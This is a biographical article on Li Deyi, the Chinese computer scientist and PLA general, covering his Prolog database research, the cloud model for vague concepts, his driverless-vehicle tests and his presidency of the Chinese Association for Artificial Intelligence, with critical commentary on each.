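# Li Deyi: a career from military computing to the presidency of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence

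## Education and early research on databases and logic

Li Deyi (李德毅, born 1944) is a Chinese computer scientist, a major general in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His best-known work is the cloud model, a method for turning vague words into numbers and back. The World Robot Conference's speaker profile, *LI Deyi*, also describes his "driving brain", software that imitates human drivers and has steered cars and buses on real roads. He also became president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, and his career draws interest largely because a general came to head the national society of a mostly civilian field.

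The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) is a national academy that advises the government. Its elected members hold the title of academician. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) is the national learned society for AI and has its own conferences and journals. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the state funder of basic research. Li headed its information science department, according to *李德毅* (2019), Hangzhou Dianzi University's profile of him as an honorary professor.

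The PLA has a separate career track for technical officers, such as engineers, doctors and scientists, whose ranks depend on professional grade and seniority rather than the size of a unit. Some become generals without ever leading troops. The missile engineer Li Xianyu, who directs a research institute of the PLA Rocket Force, is also both a major general and a CAE academician.

### Two universities in one city

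The only education listed in Li's Hangzhou Dianzi University profile is a doctorate from the University of Edinburgh. The profile does not include the date he joined the PLA. He was born in 1944, according to *Li, Deyi, 1944-*, an entry in VIAF, an international file of library name records. The entry also links him to his brother Li Deren, a well-known remote-sensing scientist.

The doctorate almost certainly came from Heriot-Watt University, which is also in Edinburgh but is separate from the University of Edinburgh. ProQuest's catalogue of dissertations lists Li's thesis, *A unified approach for high level relational query languages* (1983), under Heriot-Watt. So does the *Deyi Li* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, but dblp could have copied the catalogue, so it may not be independent evidence. A journal article that Li co-wrote in December 1983 is better support, because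 it gives the affiliation as Heriot-Watt's departments of computing and of electrical and electronic engineering. The likeliest explanation for the Hangzhou version is that someone confused "a university in Edinburgh" with "the University of Edinburgh", an easy mistake to make in Chinese or in English.

His employer in those years is harder to establish. In the same month as the article, Li and Heath (1983) presented a database project, *ILEX an intelligent relational database system*, at a symposium on small computers in San Diego. The US Department of Energy's catalogue entry for *ILEX* lists the Ministry of Electronic Industry in Peking as the research organisation. Heath worked at Heriot-Watt, so the Peking address was presumably Li's. This suggests that Li worked for a civilian ministry, though one that had grown out of the ministry for military electronics. The address does not date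 his military service or rule it out.

### Control flow and data flow

Hangzhou Dianzi University credits Li with two results that match his Edinburgh publications. It calls him the founder of a theory of paired control-flow and data-flow graphs, and it states that he proved the equivalence of relational database schemas and predicate logic. (The English half of the profile has "relational database mode", a mistranslation of the Chinese word for schema.)

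Control-flow and data-flow graphs both describe a computation with boxes and arrows. In a control-flow graph, the boxes are steps and the arrows show their order, including where the program branches depending on a test. In a data-flow graph, the boxes are operations and the arrows carry values between them, and an operation can start as soon as its inputs arrive.

A program for an electricity bill might multiply day units by the day price and night units by the night price, add the two results, and send a warning if the total passes a limit. Its data-flow graph shows that neither multiplication depends on the other, so two processors can do them at the same time. An ordinary control-flow graph unnecessarily puts one multiplication after the other, but it represents the warning naturally as a branch. A designer with both graphs can see where the work can run in parallel and where the decisions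 occur.

*System design language for the combination of data flow and control flow graphs* (Heath, Foulk and Li, 1983) presented a design tool based on both kinds of graph. Its model covered hardware as well as software, and its language, SDL, let designers describe systems whose parts run concurrently. Heath, Foulk and Li wrote SDL in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for answers that follow from them. A case study compared SDL with an earlier language, G.

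"Founder" is too strong a word for Li's role in combining data flow and control flow. Heath and colleagues describe their model as an extended one and list the combination as one of three principal classes of model for building systems, alongside pure data flow and pure control flow. Li, the third of three authors, was helping in 1983 to turn an existing idea into a usable language. Other engineers in Britain had worked on related methods for years. Aspinall, Dagless and Dowsing (1977), in *Design methods for digital systems including parallelism*, specified control flow in either program text or graphical form, with particular attention to concurrent structures. Dowsing and Dagless (1979), in *Design methods for digital systems. Part 2*, extended this work to structures that involve both control and data. A model of parallel computation at MIT in the 1960s already used graph links that carried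 data, control information or both. Li may have taken the combination further in later work.

### A table written as logic

A relational database keeps data in tables, where each row records one fact. Its schema specifies the tables' names and columns. Predicate logic is a formal language for stating facts and rules about objects and their relations. A relational database can be translated directly into this language. A table's name becomes a predicate (the name of a relation), its columns become the places in that predicate, and each row becomes one statement.

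Here is a table called `contains`, which lists the direct parts of things:

| whole | part |
|---|---|
| bicycle | wheel |
| bicycle | frame |
| wheel | rim |
| wheel | spoke |

In Prolog the same information is four facts:

```
contains(bicycle, wheel).
contains(bicycle, frame).
contains(wheel, rim).
contains(wheel, spoke).
```

To find the parts of the bicycle's parts, a database joins the table to itself. It pairs each row of one copy with each row of a second copy, which makes sixteen pairs, and keeps a pair only if the part in the first row is the whole in the second. This leaves bicycle–wheel paired with wheel–rim, and bicycle–wheel paired with wheel–spoke. Both start from the bicycle, so the answer is the last column, rim and spoke.

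The logical method is to ask for every Z that makes two statements true together:

```
contains(bicycle, Y), contains(Y, Z).
```

Prolog tries the first fact, which sets Y to wheel, and then looks for facts that begin with wheel. It finds rim and then spoke. It goes back, sets Y to frame, finds no fact that begins with frame, and stops. The two answers are the same as the join's, and the shared variable Y serves the same purpose as the join's matching columns.

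### How far the equivalence goes, and whose it was

One query doesn't prove the general result, which predates Li's thesis. Edgar Codd, the IBM researcher who proposed the relational database in 1970, showed in 1972 that his algebra of table operations and a restricted form of predicate logic can express exactly the same queries. The restriction excludes questions such as "what does the bicycle not contain?", which have no finite answer unless the asker first says which things count.

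The equivalence has limits that matter for a system written in Prolog, and one of them concerns missing rows. A database user takes the absence of a row for wheel–engine to mean that the wheel has no engine. In pure logic, the four facts above neither prove nor disprove that it has one. Keith Clark's "Negation as Failure", cited in Lloyd and Topor's *A basis for deductive database systems II* (1986), gave the standard solution, which is to treat a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails.

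Recursion is the other limit, and here logic has more reach than tables. Two rules are enough to find the parts of a bicycle at any depth:

```
inside(X, Z) :- contains(X, Z).
inside(X, Z) :- contains(X, Y), inside(Y, Z).
```

Under the first rule, a direct part counts as inside the whole, and under the second, so does anything inside that part. A database user needs another join for each further level, and Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1979 that no fixed expression in Codd's algebra covers every depth. An equivalence between relational databases and predicate logic is therefore exact only if the queries and the part of logic are specified.

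By 1983 many researchers were working on logic and databases. Othman's *Logic and PROLOG Database System* traces the use of logic back to question-answering programs, which drew conclusions from a small set of facts; researchers then applied the technique to the large sets in databases. In 1982 Veronica Dahl had published on building database systems through logic. In the spring of 1983 Vassiliou, Clifford and Jarke were working at New York University on how the reasoning part of an expert system could reach a database of facts (*Access to Specific Declarative Knowledge by Expert Systems*, 1983). In Austria, Lee was exploring logic programming as a flexible way for managers to draw inferences from company data (*Database Inferencing for Decision Support*, 1983). *LPW 1983 proceedings* (Pereira, Porto and colleagues, 1983), from a workshop in the Algarve that summer, includes a paper by Hervé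 Gallaire on logic databases.

Given that background, it is hard to credit Li with the equivalence itself. His own contribution seems to have been more practical, and the title of his thesis fairly describes it as a unified approach to query languages.

### One logical form for three languages

In the early 1980s a person who wanted to question a relational database might have to learn any of several languages, and they looked nothing alike. ISBL was a compact algebra of operations on whole tables. SQL used English keywords. In QBE, short for Query by Example, the user filled in a blank table with sample values. The bicycle query in SQL reads:

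```
SELECT b.part FROM contains a, contains b
WHERE a.whole = 'bicycle' AND a.part = b.whole
```

Li and Heath built a front end that accepted three languages, one modelled on each of these, and translated every query into a single logical form. For the bicycle example, that form would be much like the two-part Prolog question above. Only this form has to work with the data, so a programmer can change one query language without touching the others, or replace the underlying software without users noticing. They wrote the whole interface in Prolog.

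The system also included "a simple but effective dynamic optimisation strategy", according to the abstract of *ILEX*. Some such strategy is nearly essential in Prolog, because the order of the conditions changes the amount of work. If the parts table had 10,000 rows and Prolog started with `contains(bicycle, Y)`, it would find two values of Y and follow up only those. If it started with `contains(Y, Z)`, it would go through all 10,000 rows and check for each whether the bicycle contains Y. Both orders give the same answers, but the second takes thousands of times as many steps.

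Li and Heath expected the design to cut costs and make database software more flexible, but the abstract reports no timings or user trials to support this. In 1988, five years after the San Diego symposium, Howells, Fiddian and Gray published their own Prolog system for translating between query languages. This suggests that Li was early in building a working translator, which is a real achievement, though a more modest one than proving that databases and logic are equivalent.

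### The Prolog books

Within a year, Li turned this line of research into a 207-page book, *A PROLOG database system* (1984), which he wrote alone. Research Studies Press in Letchworth, England, published it in a series on computer engineering, and VIAF also lists a Japanese version.

The dblp bibliography lists only two items by Li from the 1980s, his thesis and a 1988 conference paper, and leaves out ILEX, the SDL article and both of his Prolog books. For later years, it includes papers on convex geometry and on the gait of patients with knee arthritis, which are probably by other people called Deyi Li. It is therefore not a reliable check on Hangzhou Dianzi University's figure of more than 140 journal papers.

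In the 1988 paper, with Dongbo Liu as first author, Li turned to fuzzy reasoning from Horn clauses, which are Prolog-style rules in which one conclusion follows from a list of conditions. *A fuzzy PROLOG database system* (Li and Liu, 1990) expanded the theme to 426 pages, twice the length of the first book, and covered fuzzy relational databases, a fuzzy version of a structured query language, and ways to handle incomplete information.

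In ordinary Prolog, a fact is either in the database or not, but in a fuzzy database a fact can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Suppose a firm wants an experienced engineer who lives nearby, and its database lists Anna as experienced to degree 0.8 and as living nearby to degree 0.6. Under the most common rule for "and", a conclusion takes the lowest degree among its conditions, so Anna suits the job to degree 0.6. The search for answers therefore has to keep track of these degrees as well as the names.

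*A Fuzzy Logic Programming Language for Modeling Vague Knowledge* (2010) divides research on fuzzy logic programming into several lines and places Li and Liu's book in one that began with Richard Lee in 1972. Work in that line replaces resolution, the basic step by which a logic program draws a conclusion, with a fuzzy version. Another line keeps more of that step unchanged but alters how the program matches one term with another. Specialists still cited the book twenty years after its publication, as one contribution to a field that the paper describes as lacking firm standards.

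Whatever inference rule is chosen, fuzzy databases also have the awkward feature of expressing vague judgments as exact numbers, such as Anna's 0.8. Ten managers asked how experienced she is would give ten different figures, but the database stores only one. Li's later cloud model was an attempt to represent this variation.

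## Military-affiliated research, the cloud model and election to the Academy

In 2000 Li was working at the China Electronic System Engineering Corporation in Beijing, according to the address on his sole-authored paper *Uncertainty in Knowledge Representation* (2000), which does not give his job title. Neither his biography from Hangzhou Dianzi University nor the one for Li and Du's book *Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* gives a date for his return to China, his first post there or his promotion to major general, the lowest of the PLA's general ranks.

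The corporation's civilian-sounding name is weak evidence that the work was civilian, because PLA research units have often published under company names. The paper's two grants are also weak evidence, because they came from the 863 and 973 programmes, which both funded a great deal of civilian work. China started the 863 programme in March 1986, hence the number, after four senior scientists urged Deng Xiaoping to invest in advanced technology. The 973 programme, named after March 1997, paid for basic research.

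### Command systems and the 61st Research Institute

Hangzhou Dianzi University credits Li with research and development on major national electronic information systems and with eleven national, provincial and ministerial prizes, but it doesn't name the systems or the prizes. His honorary presidency of China's command and control society is a better clue to his field.

The PLA's older term for that field is command automation, meaning the computers and communication links that carry reports up to a headquarters and orders back down. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces the PLA's early efforts to a pilot project that Premier Zhou Enlai ordered in 1973.

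If Li helped to build such systems, the 61st Research Institute of the General Staff Department, then the PLA's central staff, was an obvious place to do so. The institute had already built command systems when it began work on the "integrated command platform" in 2003, according to Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations*. The platform, which let different services share data, took six years and involved 8,000 people from more than 300 military units, companies and research institutes.

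Pollpeter and colleagues name Wang Jianxin as the platform's chief designer and do not mention Li. Neither of Li's two biographies mentions the institute. His rank and field make a link plausible, but those sources don't establish one. They document a company address in 2000 and, without dates, a general's rank and an honorary office.

### From a word to a cloud

Li's published research from these years is much better documented. It addressed how to store a vague judgment without false precision, a problem his fuzzy databases had left open. In fuzzy-set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, a formula called a membership function gives the degree to which an object fits a vague word. The function for "young" might give 1 for age 25 and 0.41 for age 29, and it always gives the same degree for a given age.

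In 1995 Li, Meng Haijun and Shi Xuemei proposed letting the degree vary at random around a stable tendency. They called one value with its degree a "cloud drop", and a large number of drops a cloud. (The name has nothing to do with cloud computing, a term that became common about a decade later.)

Three numbers define a cloud. The expected value, Ex, is the most typical example of the concept. The entropy, En, is the concept's breadth, and in practice it works as a standard deviation. The hyper-entropy, He, measures how unsettled that breadth is. Sun, Zhang and Qiu (2023), in *A Survey on Cloud Model*, give the procedure that turns these three numbers into drops:

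1. Draw a number En' from a normal distribution with mean En and standard deviation He.
2. Draw a value x from a normal distribution with mean Ex and standard deviation En' (without its sign, if En' happens to be negative).
3. Give x the membership exp(−(x − Ex)² / (2En'²)).
4. Repeat until there are enough drops.

Suppose "young" has Ex = 25, En = 3 and He = 0.3. If the first step produces En' = 3.2, a 29-year-old is young to degree exp(−16/20.48), or about 0.46. If it produces 2.7, the same person is young to degree exp(−16/14.58), or about 0.33. Roughly 95% of the draws of En' fall between 2.4 and 3.6, which gives these memberships:

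| Age | En' = 2.4 | En' = 3.0 | En' = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 29 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 31 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

On a graph, the drops form a bell-shaped band that is thin at the top and the far ends and thickest on the slopes, a little past age 29. This fits ordinary experience quite well, since people argue much more about whether 29 is young than about whether 25 or 60 is. When He is zero, the band shrinks to a single curve, the ordinary fuzzy membership function.

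### From data back to a word

The reverse procedure recovers the three numbers from data. An early version needed a membership for every value, which real data rarely include. In 2004 Liu Changyu, Li and two colleagues published a version that needs only the values, such as a list of ages that people gave as examples of "young".

The mean of the list estimates Ex. The average distance from that mean, multiplied by √(π/2), estimates En, because in a normal distribution the average distance is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The random breadth makes the variance of x equal to En² + He², so subtracting En² from the measured variance gives He². For "young", the variance is 9.09 and En² is 9, so He² is 0.09 and He is 0.3.

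He, the only parameter that distinguishes a cloud from an ordinary bell curve, is the hardest of the three to estimate from data because He² is a small difference between two large numbers. Even in a sample of 1,000 ages from this cloud, the standard error of the estimated He² is about 0.15, larger than the true value of 0.09. In roughly a quarter of such samples, the estimated He² is negative, so He has no real value.

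Other procedures build new concepts from old ones. To merge two clouds into a broader one, the user adds their entropies and averages their expected values and hyper-entropies, weighted by entropy. Merging "young" (25, 3, 0.3) with "middle-aged" (45, 5, 0.5) gives (37.5, 8, 0.425), which might represent "of working age".

### Pendulums, databases and radios

By 2000 Li could list four uses of the method: data mining, intelligent control, frequency-hopping radio and the evaluation of large systems. In the abstract, he claims clear results in all four but gives no figures. He also offers a new numerical account of the 24 solar terms, points in the traditional Chinese calendar such as Great Heat and Frost's Descent.

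Control is the best documented of the four. An inverted pendulum is a pole balanced on its end that falls unless a motor keeps moving its base. A conventional controller usually needs an accurate mathematical model of the apparatus. A cloud controller instead uses rules such as "if the pole leans slightly, push gently", with one cloud representing "slightly" and another representing "gently".

Suppose "slightly" has Ex = 5 degrees and En = 1, "gently" has Ex = 10 newtons and En = 2, and the pole leans by 4 degrees. The controller draws an En' for the first cloud, perhaps 1.1, and calculates that 4 degrees counts as "slightly" to degree 0.66. It then draws an En' for the second cloud, perhaps 1.9, and calculates the two forces that count as "gently" to the same degree, about 8.3 and 11.7 newtons. It applies the lower force because the lean is below its typical value of 5 degrees. Since the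 controller draws new En' values each time, the same lean would produce a slightly different force a moment later.

In 1999 Li used several such rules together to balance one, two and then three linked poles with a single motor. Sun and colleagues say the controller was highly robust and could switch between different patterns of balance, four of them with three poles. A triple pendulum is hard to keep upright, so the result showed that cloud rules can control a difficult machine. It did not show that the randomness helped, which would require a comparison with the same rules and the parameter He set to zero.

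A data-mining program that sorts customers into age bands of 20–29 and 30–39 treats people aged 29 and 30 as different kinds of customer. Du Yi, Song and Li (2000) instead divided such ranges with clouds, so that a customer near a boundary could belong partly to both groups, and then searched for rules linking one attribute to another.

Of the four, frequency-hopping radio has the most obvious military interest. The transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a sequence that an enemy doesn't know, which makes the signal hard to jam or intercept. Other military researchers later used the cloud model too. *Research on Weapon Equipment Risk Assessment Based on Cloud Reasoning Model* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2011) applied it to the risks of developing weapons; its first author is Li Xiaosong, not Li Deyi. Sun and colleagues also list studies of warship readiness and of satellite links under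 jamming, but most of their examples are civilian, including coastal erosion, offshore wind farms, mine roofs and recommendation systems that predict a user's ratings, like those used for films.

### What probability and fuzzy sets already offered

Much of this is familiar from statistics. The x values in a cloud follow a scale mixture of normals, which is a normal distribution whose spread is itself random. Fuzzy-set theory also had ways to make a membership degree uncertain. In 1975 Zadeh proposed type-2 fuzzy sets, in which the degree is itself fuzzy, and in 1981 Kaoru Hirota published on probabilistic sets, in which the degree is a random variable. So it is fair to ask what the cloud model added.

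In *Study on the Universality of the Normal Cloud Model*, Li and Liu Changyu (2004) in effect replied that probability theory handles randomness and fuzzy-set theory handles vagueness, but a word like "young" involves both. In the cloud model, a single number, En, governs both. They also argued that the model is less demanding to use. A normal distribution arises under fairly strict conditions, typically when many small independent influences add up, and the cloud model loosens those conditions by making the spread random. The user also does not have to specify an exact membership function, which Li and Liu saw as the bottleneck of applied fuzzy-set theory, but only the curve around which the membership degrees scatter.

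The reply makes a sound case that the model is convenient, because three numbers with readable meanings and short procedures in both directions are easier to use than a general type-2 fuzzy set. Its case that the model is universal is much weaker, although the English abstract states that the paper proves universality. The mathematics can show that the model is flexible, but finding out whether people's concepts have this shape requires experiments on people.

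The cloud above represents "young" poorly. A 15-year-old is as far from its centre as a 35-year-old and so counts as young only to a degree of about 0.004, which is absurd. A modeller can fix this by giving every age below 25 a membership of 1, but the result is no longer a normal cloud.

The model also represents disagreement only about a concept's breadth, not about its centre. Age 25 gets a membership of exactly 1 whatever value En' takes. A single cloud of this kind therefore cannot represent a group in which half think of 20 as the typical young age and half think of 30.

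This matters for a property Li's group called atomization. When He exceeds a third of En, zero lies within three standard deviations of the mean of En', so some draws of the breadth are close to zero and their drops land almost on Ex, while other drops scatter widely. Sun and colleagues suggest that a cloud with He at about 0.98 times En could represent a concept on which people can hardly agree. Even then, everyone in the model agrees completely about the typical example. *Atomized Feature in Cloud Based Evolutionary Algorithm* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2009) covers a clearer use of atomization, in search programs that breed new solutions from good existing ones. If the best solution so far serves as Ex, a large He keeps many of its offspring nearby and sends a few far away, where there may be better solutions.

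Li, Liu Changyu and Gan Wenyan later published a proof that the drops become heavy-tailed as the parameter He grows, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Sun and colleagues think this could suit human affairs, where rare events matter. But the term applies only loosely, because a strictly heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and a normal cloud's tail eventually shrinks at about an exponential rate. A cloud would therefore still understate the likelihood of the largest financial crashes or wars.

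Even Sun and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the model, still saw a need for better ways to set and interpret its three numbers, stronger basic theory, and an account of how clouds differ from related models, twenty-eight years after the first paper. Several of the applied studies they cite claim better results than traditional methods, but the survey doesn't compare the figures or test the methods side by side. The cloud model has become popular, at least in Chinese engineering, but whether it works better than older methods remains unsettled.

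### The co-authors and the book

Li developed the model with a changing group of colleagues and students. These are the main ones, with work from the bibliography of Sun and colleagues:

| Co-author | Work with Li |
|---|---|
| Meng Haijun, Shi Xuemei | the first cloud paper (1995) |
| Di Kaichang, Li Deren | clouds for mining geographical data (1999–2000) |
| Du Yi | association rules (2000); *Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* |
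| Liu Changyu | the reverse procedure and the universality argument (2004) |
| Gan Wenyan | the cloud as a model of cognition (2009); the heavy-tail proof, both with Liu Changyu |
| Zhang Guangwei | recommendation systems (2007); evolutionary algorithms (2008) |

Some of these ties were through the army. Du received his doctorate from the PLA University of Science and Technology in Nanjing in 2000, and the university's journal published two of the group's papers on the cloud model that year. Li Deyi also had ties outside the army. His brother, Li Deren, worked on maps and satellite images, and in 1998 Li Deyi published on the cloud model with Jiawei Han, a leading data-mining researcher then in Canada. He presented the work at open conferences abroad, including one in Melbourne that year.

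*Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* came out in Chinese in 2005 and in English in 2007. In the later edition, Li and Du place the cloud model within a larger programme they call cognitive physics, which uses ideas from physics such as fields and potentials to describe how data points influence one another. The edition also adds stricter proofs and ends with a chapter on cloud computing, where "cloud" has a different meaning.

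### The Academy and the science foundation

Li became a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1999, according to the biography that accompanies Li and Du's book. The biography doesn't give his division or the grounds for his election. His work would fit naturally in the division of information and electronic engineering. The cloud model was only four years old at the time, and the Academy elects people for engineering achievements, so his unnamed electronic systems may well have counted as much as his theory, or more.

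After Li's election, the Academy's journal published much of the work on the cloud model, including the triple-pendulum paper, the 2000 paper, the universality argument and the heavy-tail proof. The journal is respectable, but its readers are engineers of every kind, and few would be specialists in probability or fuzzy sets.

Li's time as head of information science at the National Natural Science Foundation of China is harder to date, because Hangzhou Dianzi University gives no years for it. The department handles grants for electronics, computing and automation across the country. The Foundation also funded some of Li's own research. Li and Liu acknowledge two of its grants, both with numbers beginning with 6, the code for information science. Without dates for his tenure, it is unclear whether he was running the department when it awarded them.

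## Self-driving cars, university posts and the leadership of the AI association

By December 2016 Li had spent about ten years on driverless cars, according to an interview with him that Zhejiang Online published that month. The subject suited the inventor of the cloud model because human driving is uncertain. Even a commuter who drives the same road every day has habits that vary slightly, such as the gap to the car in front and the moment of braking. According to Li's profile at the World Robot Conference, his driving software is called iDrive and is meant to imitate this uncertainty.

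### How the driving brain works

A self-driving car has to turn readings from cameras, laser scanners, radar and satellite positioning into commands for the wheel and pedals. Test cars carry different sensors in different places, so engineers who write a program around one car usually have to rewrite much of it for the next. Li and Gao Hongbo, a younger vehicle researcher, addressed this problem in a 2018 paper in *Engineering*, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's English-language journal. In their design a standard picture of the driving situation sits between the sensors and the decisions:

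1. Separate modules process the data from each sensor and from a stored map.
2. The software combines the results into one picture of the surroundings, in a fixed format.
3. The decision module reads only this picture and chooses an action, such as following, changing lane or stopping.
4. Control software carries out the action.

If the engineers replace a camera or move a scanner, they have to change only the first step. Li's group drew the picture as a radar-like chart of right of way, meaning the space the car can safely claim at that moment. The cells are small near the car and larger further off, which saves computing effort because a half-metre error that would matter a great deal beside the door hardly matters a hundred metres ahead.

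The driving brain also has a memory, which Li described in the interview as replaceable. He said a taxi driver who knows Beijing by heart would need at least two years to learn Tianjin equally well, but a car might manage it in two days if someone swapped its memory. The comparison leaves out the work of making the Tianjin memory. A car has to cover the city first with its sensors running, and again whenever the roads change. After that, every car can have a copy at almost no cost.

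Li's profiles contain no explanation of how iDrive reproduces human variability, but it could use a cloud, much as Li did to balance pendulums. If the habit is to stay two seconds behind the car in front, with an entropy of 0.2 seconds and a small hyper-entropy, the software might set a gap of 40 metres one time and 51 another at 80 km/h. Passengers may find this more natural than a constant gap of 44 metres, and other drivers may find the car easier to anticipate.

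The randomness also has drawbacks. About one draw in 740 would fall below 1.4 seconds, which would happen roughly every two hours if the software drew a new gap every ten seconds. A safe version needs a firm minimum gap. Testers would also find faults harder to reproduce, because the car might behave differently the next time. A designer would want to copy only the human variability that reflects driving style, since some of it is error.

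### Beijing to Tianjin, Zhengzhou to Kaifeng

In 2012 Li's group made eighteen driverless runs from Beijing to Tianjin and wrote a report on each. The group counted how often the car stopped, turned its steering wheel and braked. In the interview, Li did not give these totals, the distance or the number of times a person took over. Chinese press reports from November 2012 describe a drive of about 114 kilometres on this route, at roughly 80 km/h, by a car from the PLA's Military Transportation University. This drive was almost certainly one of the eighteen.

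Li called the road "closed" (封闭). The word may mean only that it was an expressway, with no crossings or pedestrians, or it may mean that the organisers kept other traffic away, which would have made the test much easier.

Li was proud that the car did without the expensive laser scanner used on many leading test vehicles of the time. That American device sat on the roof, swept the surroundings with 64 beams and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Li's car used only "relatively simple" radar, a word that in Chinese can also cover cheaper laser scanners. Managing without the expensive scanner was a real engineering achievement, though limited sensing is also least of a problem on an expressway, where everything nearby moves in the same direction.

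The profile printed with the interview credits Li with the first driverless trips on real roads from Beijing to Tianjin and from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. These could have been the first only on those routes, because a car from China's National University of Defense Technology had already driven 286 kilometres of expressway from Changsha to Wuhan in July 2011, with a person taking over for a small part of the way.

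Li worked with Yutong, a large bus manufacturer based in Zhengzhou, on the tests in the city. According to the profile, a car made the Kaifeng trip, but the best-known run there was by a Yutong bus. Yutong says the bus drove 32.6 kilometres on open road in August 2015 and passed through 26 junctions with traffic lights without anyone intervening. Traffic lights and turning cars make this a harder test than an expressway.

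A single run without interventions is still weak evidence of safety. After 32.6 kilometres with none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about one intervention every 11 kilometres, by the usual statistical rule. To show that a bus needs an intervention less than once in 10,000 kilometres, its makers would have to drive it about 30,000 kilometres without any.

By the end of 2016, Yutong was also running a driverless staff bus inside its new-energy vehicle plant. Li grouped it with port vehicles that carry cargo to warehouses and shuttles at British airports, all of which follow fixed routes with few people around. He said such uses had already brought driverless vehicles into ordinary people's lives and that the age of intelligent driving had come. He preferred to call driverless cars "wheeled robots" because they had uses away from roads.

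### President of the association

The dates of Li's presidency of the CAAI are uncertain. He held the post in December 2016, according to the profile with his interview, and still held it in November 2019, according to Hangzhou Dianzi University. Dai Qionghai, a Tsinghua professor of automation, opened the association's conference in Hangzhou as its president on 25 July 2020, and Tsinghua University listed Li among the guests as "Honorary Director". Li therefore probably handed over the presidency between November 2019 and July 2020, unless Hangzhou Dianzi University's profile of him was already out of date when it was posted.

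"Director", "chairman" and "president" all translate the same Chinese title, 理事长, so "Honorary Director" was not a lesser post. Li's predecessor was probably Zhong Yixin, an information scientist at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who led the association for much of the 2000s. Dai still headed the association in July 2025, when China Daily (2025) reported his speech to a scientific congress in Beijing.

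The association grew more visible under Li. In 2016 it held the first Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference. The 2020 conference had twenty forums and, by the association's count, more than 2.6 million online viewers on its first day. Dai was president by then, but most of the conference's growth came under Li.

The association also named its first fellows, members recognized for exceptional scientific contributions. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Zheng Nanning and Xu Zongben elected to be CAAI fellows*, from January 2018, lists seven fellows with ties to that university, among them Tan Tieniu and Li Bohu. Learned societies in many countries have such a rank, which costs little and gives them some say over who counts as eminent. It is unclear how much of this was Li's doing, since a society's president normally shares such decisions with a council.

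China's government issued its national plan for AI in July 2017, during Li's term. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) summarises its aims for 2030 as world leadership in AI innovation and an industry worth a trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Even the Hangzhou profile, written two years later, doesn't credit Li with any part in the plan, though as an academician and head of the national society he would have been a natural person to consult. The scientist most closely associated with the plan's preparation is Pan Yunhe, who led the Academy of Engineering's study of what it called AI 2.0.

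### The interview of December 2016

Li told his interviewer that 2016 was the first year of AI and that the next fifteen to twenty years would be the age of AI. He said that AI would develop far beyond most people's estimates and change most industries and even some countries. Seven months before the national plan, he was already describing AI as a contest in which China was doing well, citing 15,745 Chinese patent applications, the second-highest total in the world. Kania gives the same figure but warns that more patent applications do not necessarily mean better ones.

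Li argued that people should feel some awe towards AI because machines can copy what they learn to one another. The child of a great English scholar still has to memorise every word, but if one machine recognises speech with 97% accuracy, every other machine can in principle do the same. This is a sound argument about how fast a skill can spread once a machine has it, but it doesn't address how hard the next skill will be to acquire.

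He was less accurate about AlphaGo, the Go program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 that March. Li said that human players taught the program and that its games with the professional Fan Hui advanced it from version 13 to version 18. AlphaGo began with records of human games but then improved mostly by playing against itself, which made it less likely to be limited to the level of human players.

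Li did not expect machines to overtake people in every respect. He said that brain science offered no concrete way to build an artificial brain, and that only intelligence in particular fields was easy to achieve. He compared life with robots to a dance in which people would lead. His example of a more "elegant" life was a farmer who supervises a hundred driverless tractors from a control room instead of walking behind an ox. He said that tractors guided by BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, were already ploughing in Xinjiang and the far north-east.

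The interviewer also asked about the Communist Party's campaign against corruption. Li proposed that investigators load case files and past decisions into a computer. The computer would match each case to the relevant disciplinary rules and offer a first judgment, but Li did not discuss how to handle its errors.

### Machine cognition in 2026

In *Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here* (*Science & Technology Review*, 2026), Li divides human history into three cognitive revolutions. Writing and education brought the first, about 5,000 years ago, and modern science the second, over the past 500 years. AI is bringing the third, in which human and machine intelligence create together. He holds that both kinds of intelligence rest on the same four elements: matter, energy, structure and time. His programme still includes the cloud model as a way to formalise human uncertainty.

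Li calls the machine's advantage in speed "brute-force thinking." He puts a human life at about three billion seconds, a human cycle of thought at a millisecond or more, and a machine cycle at a trillionth of a second. At one thought per millisecond, a lifetime comes to three trillion cycles, which the machine completes in three seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but a clock cycle is not equivalent to a human thought, because billions of neurons work in parallel during each human cycle. Ordinary processors are also slower than he assumes, taking a few hundred trillionths of a second per cycle.

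His other example is the number pi. Mathematicians took about 800 years to add four or so decimal places, from Archimedes' value to Zu Chongzhi's, while computers went from about 2,000 places to a trillion in some sixty years. But pi is an unusually favourable case, because the method is known and anyone can check the answer.

The article marks a change from 2016. Li now expects machines to surpass people in intelligence as a matter of course, just as they have in strength, and he cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in support of the third revolution. His discussion of ethics is general. He treats anxiety about AI as a reflection of people's unease about themselves, and asks how they can live with more wisdom, self-discipline, dignity and elegance. He proposes no rules on who should control powerful systems or answer for their mistakes. He also proposes none on how armies should use them, which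 is striking because he signed the article from a military academy.

### University posts and honours

In 2016 Li was a part-time professor (兼职教授) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at the PLA's National Defence University. The title normally means that the holder's main job is elsewhere. By November 2019 he was an honorary professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, a looser tie that need not involve teaching. His profiles give no starting dates for these posts and list no full-time university chair.

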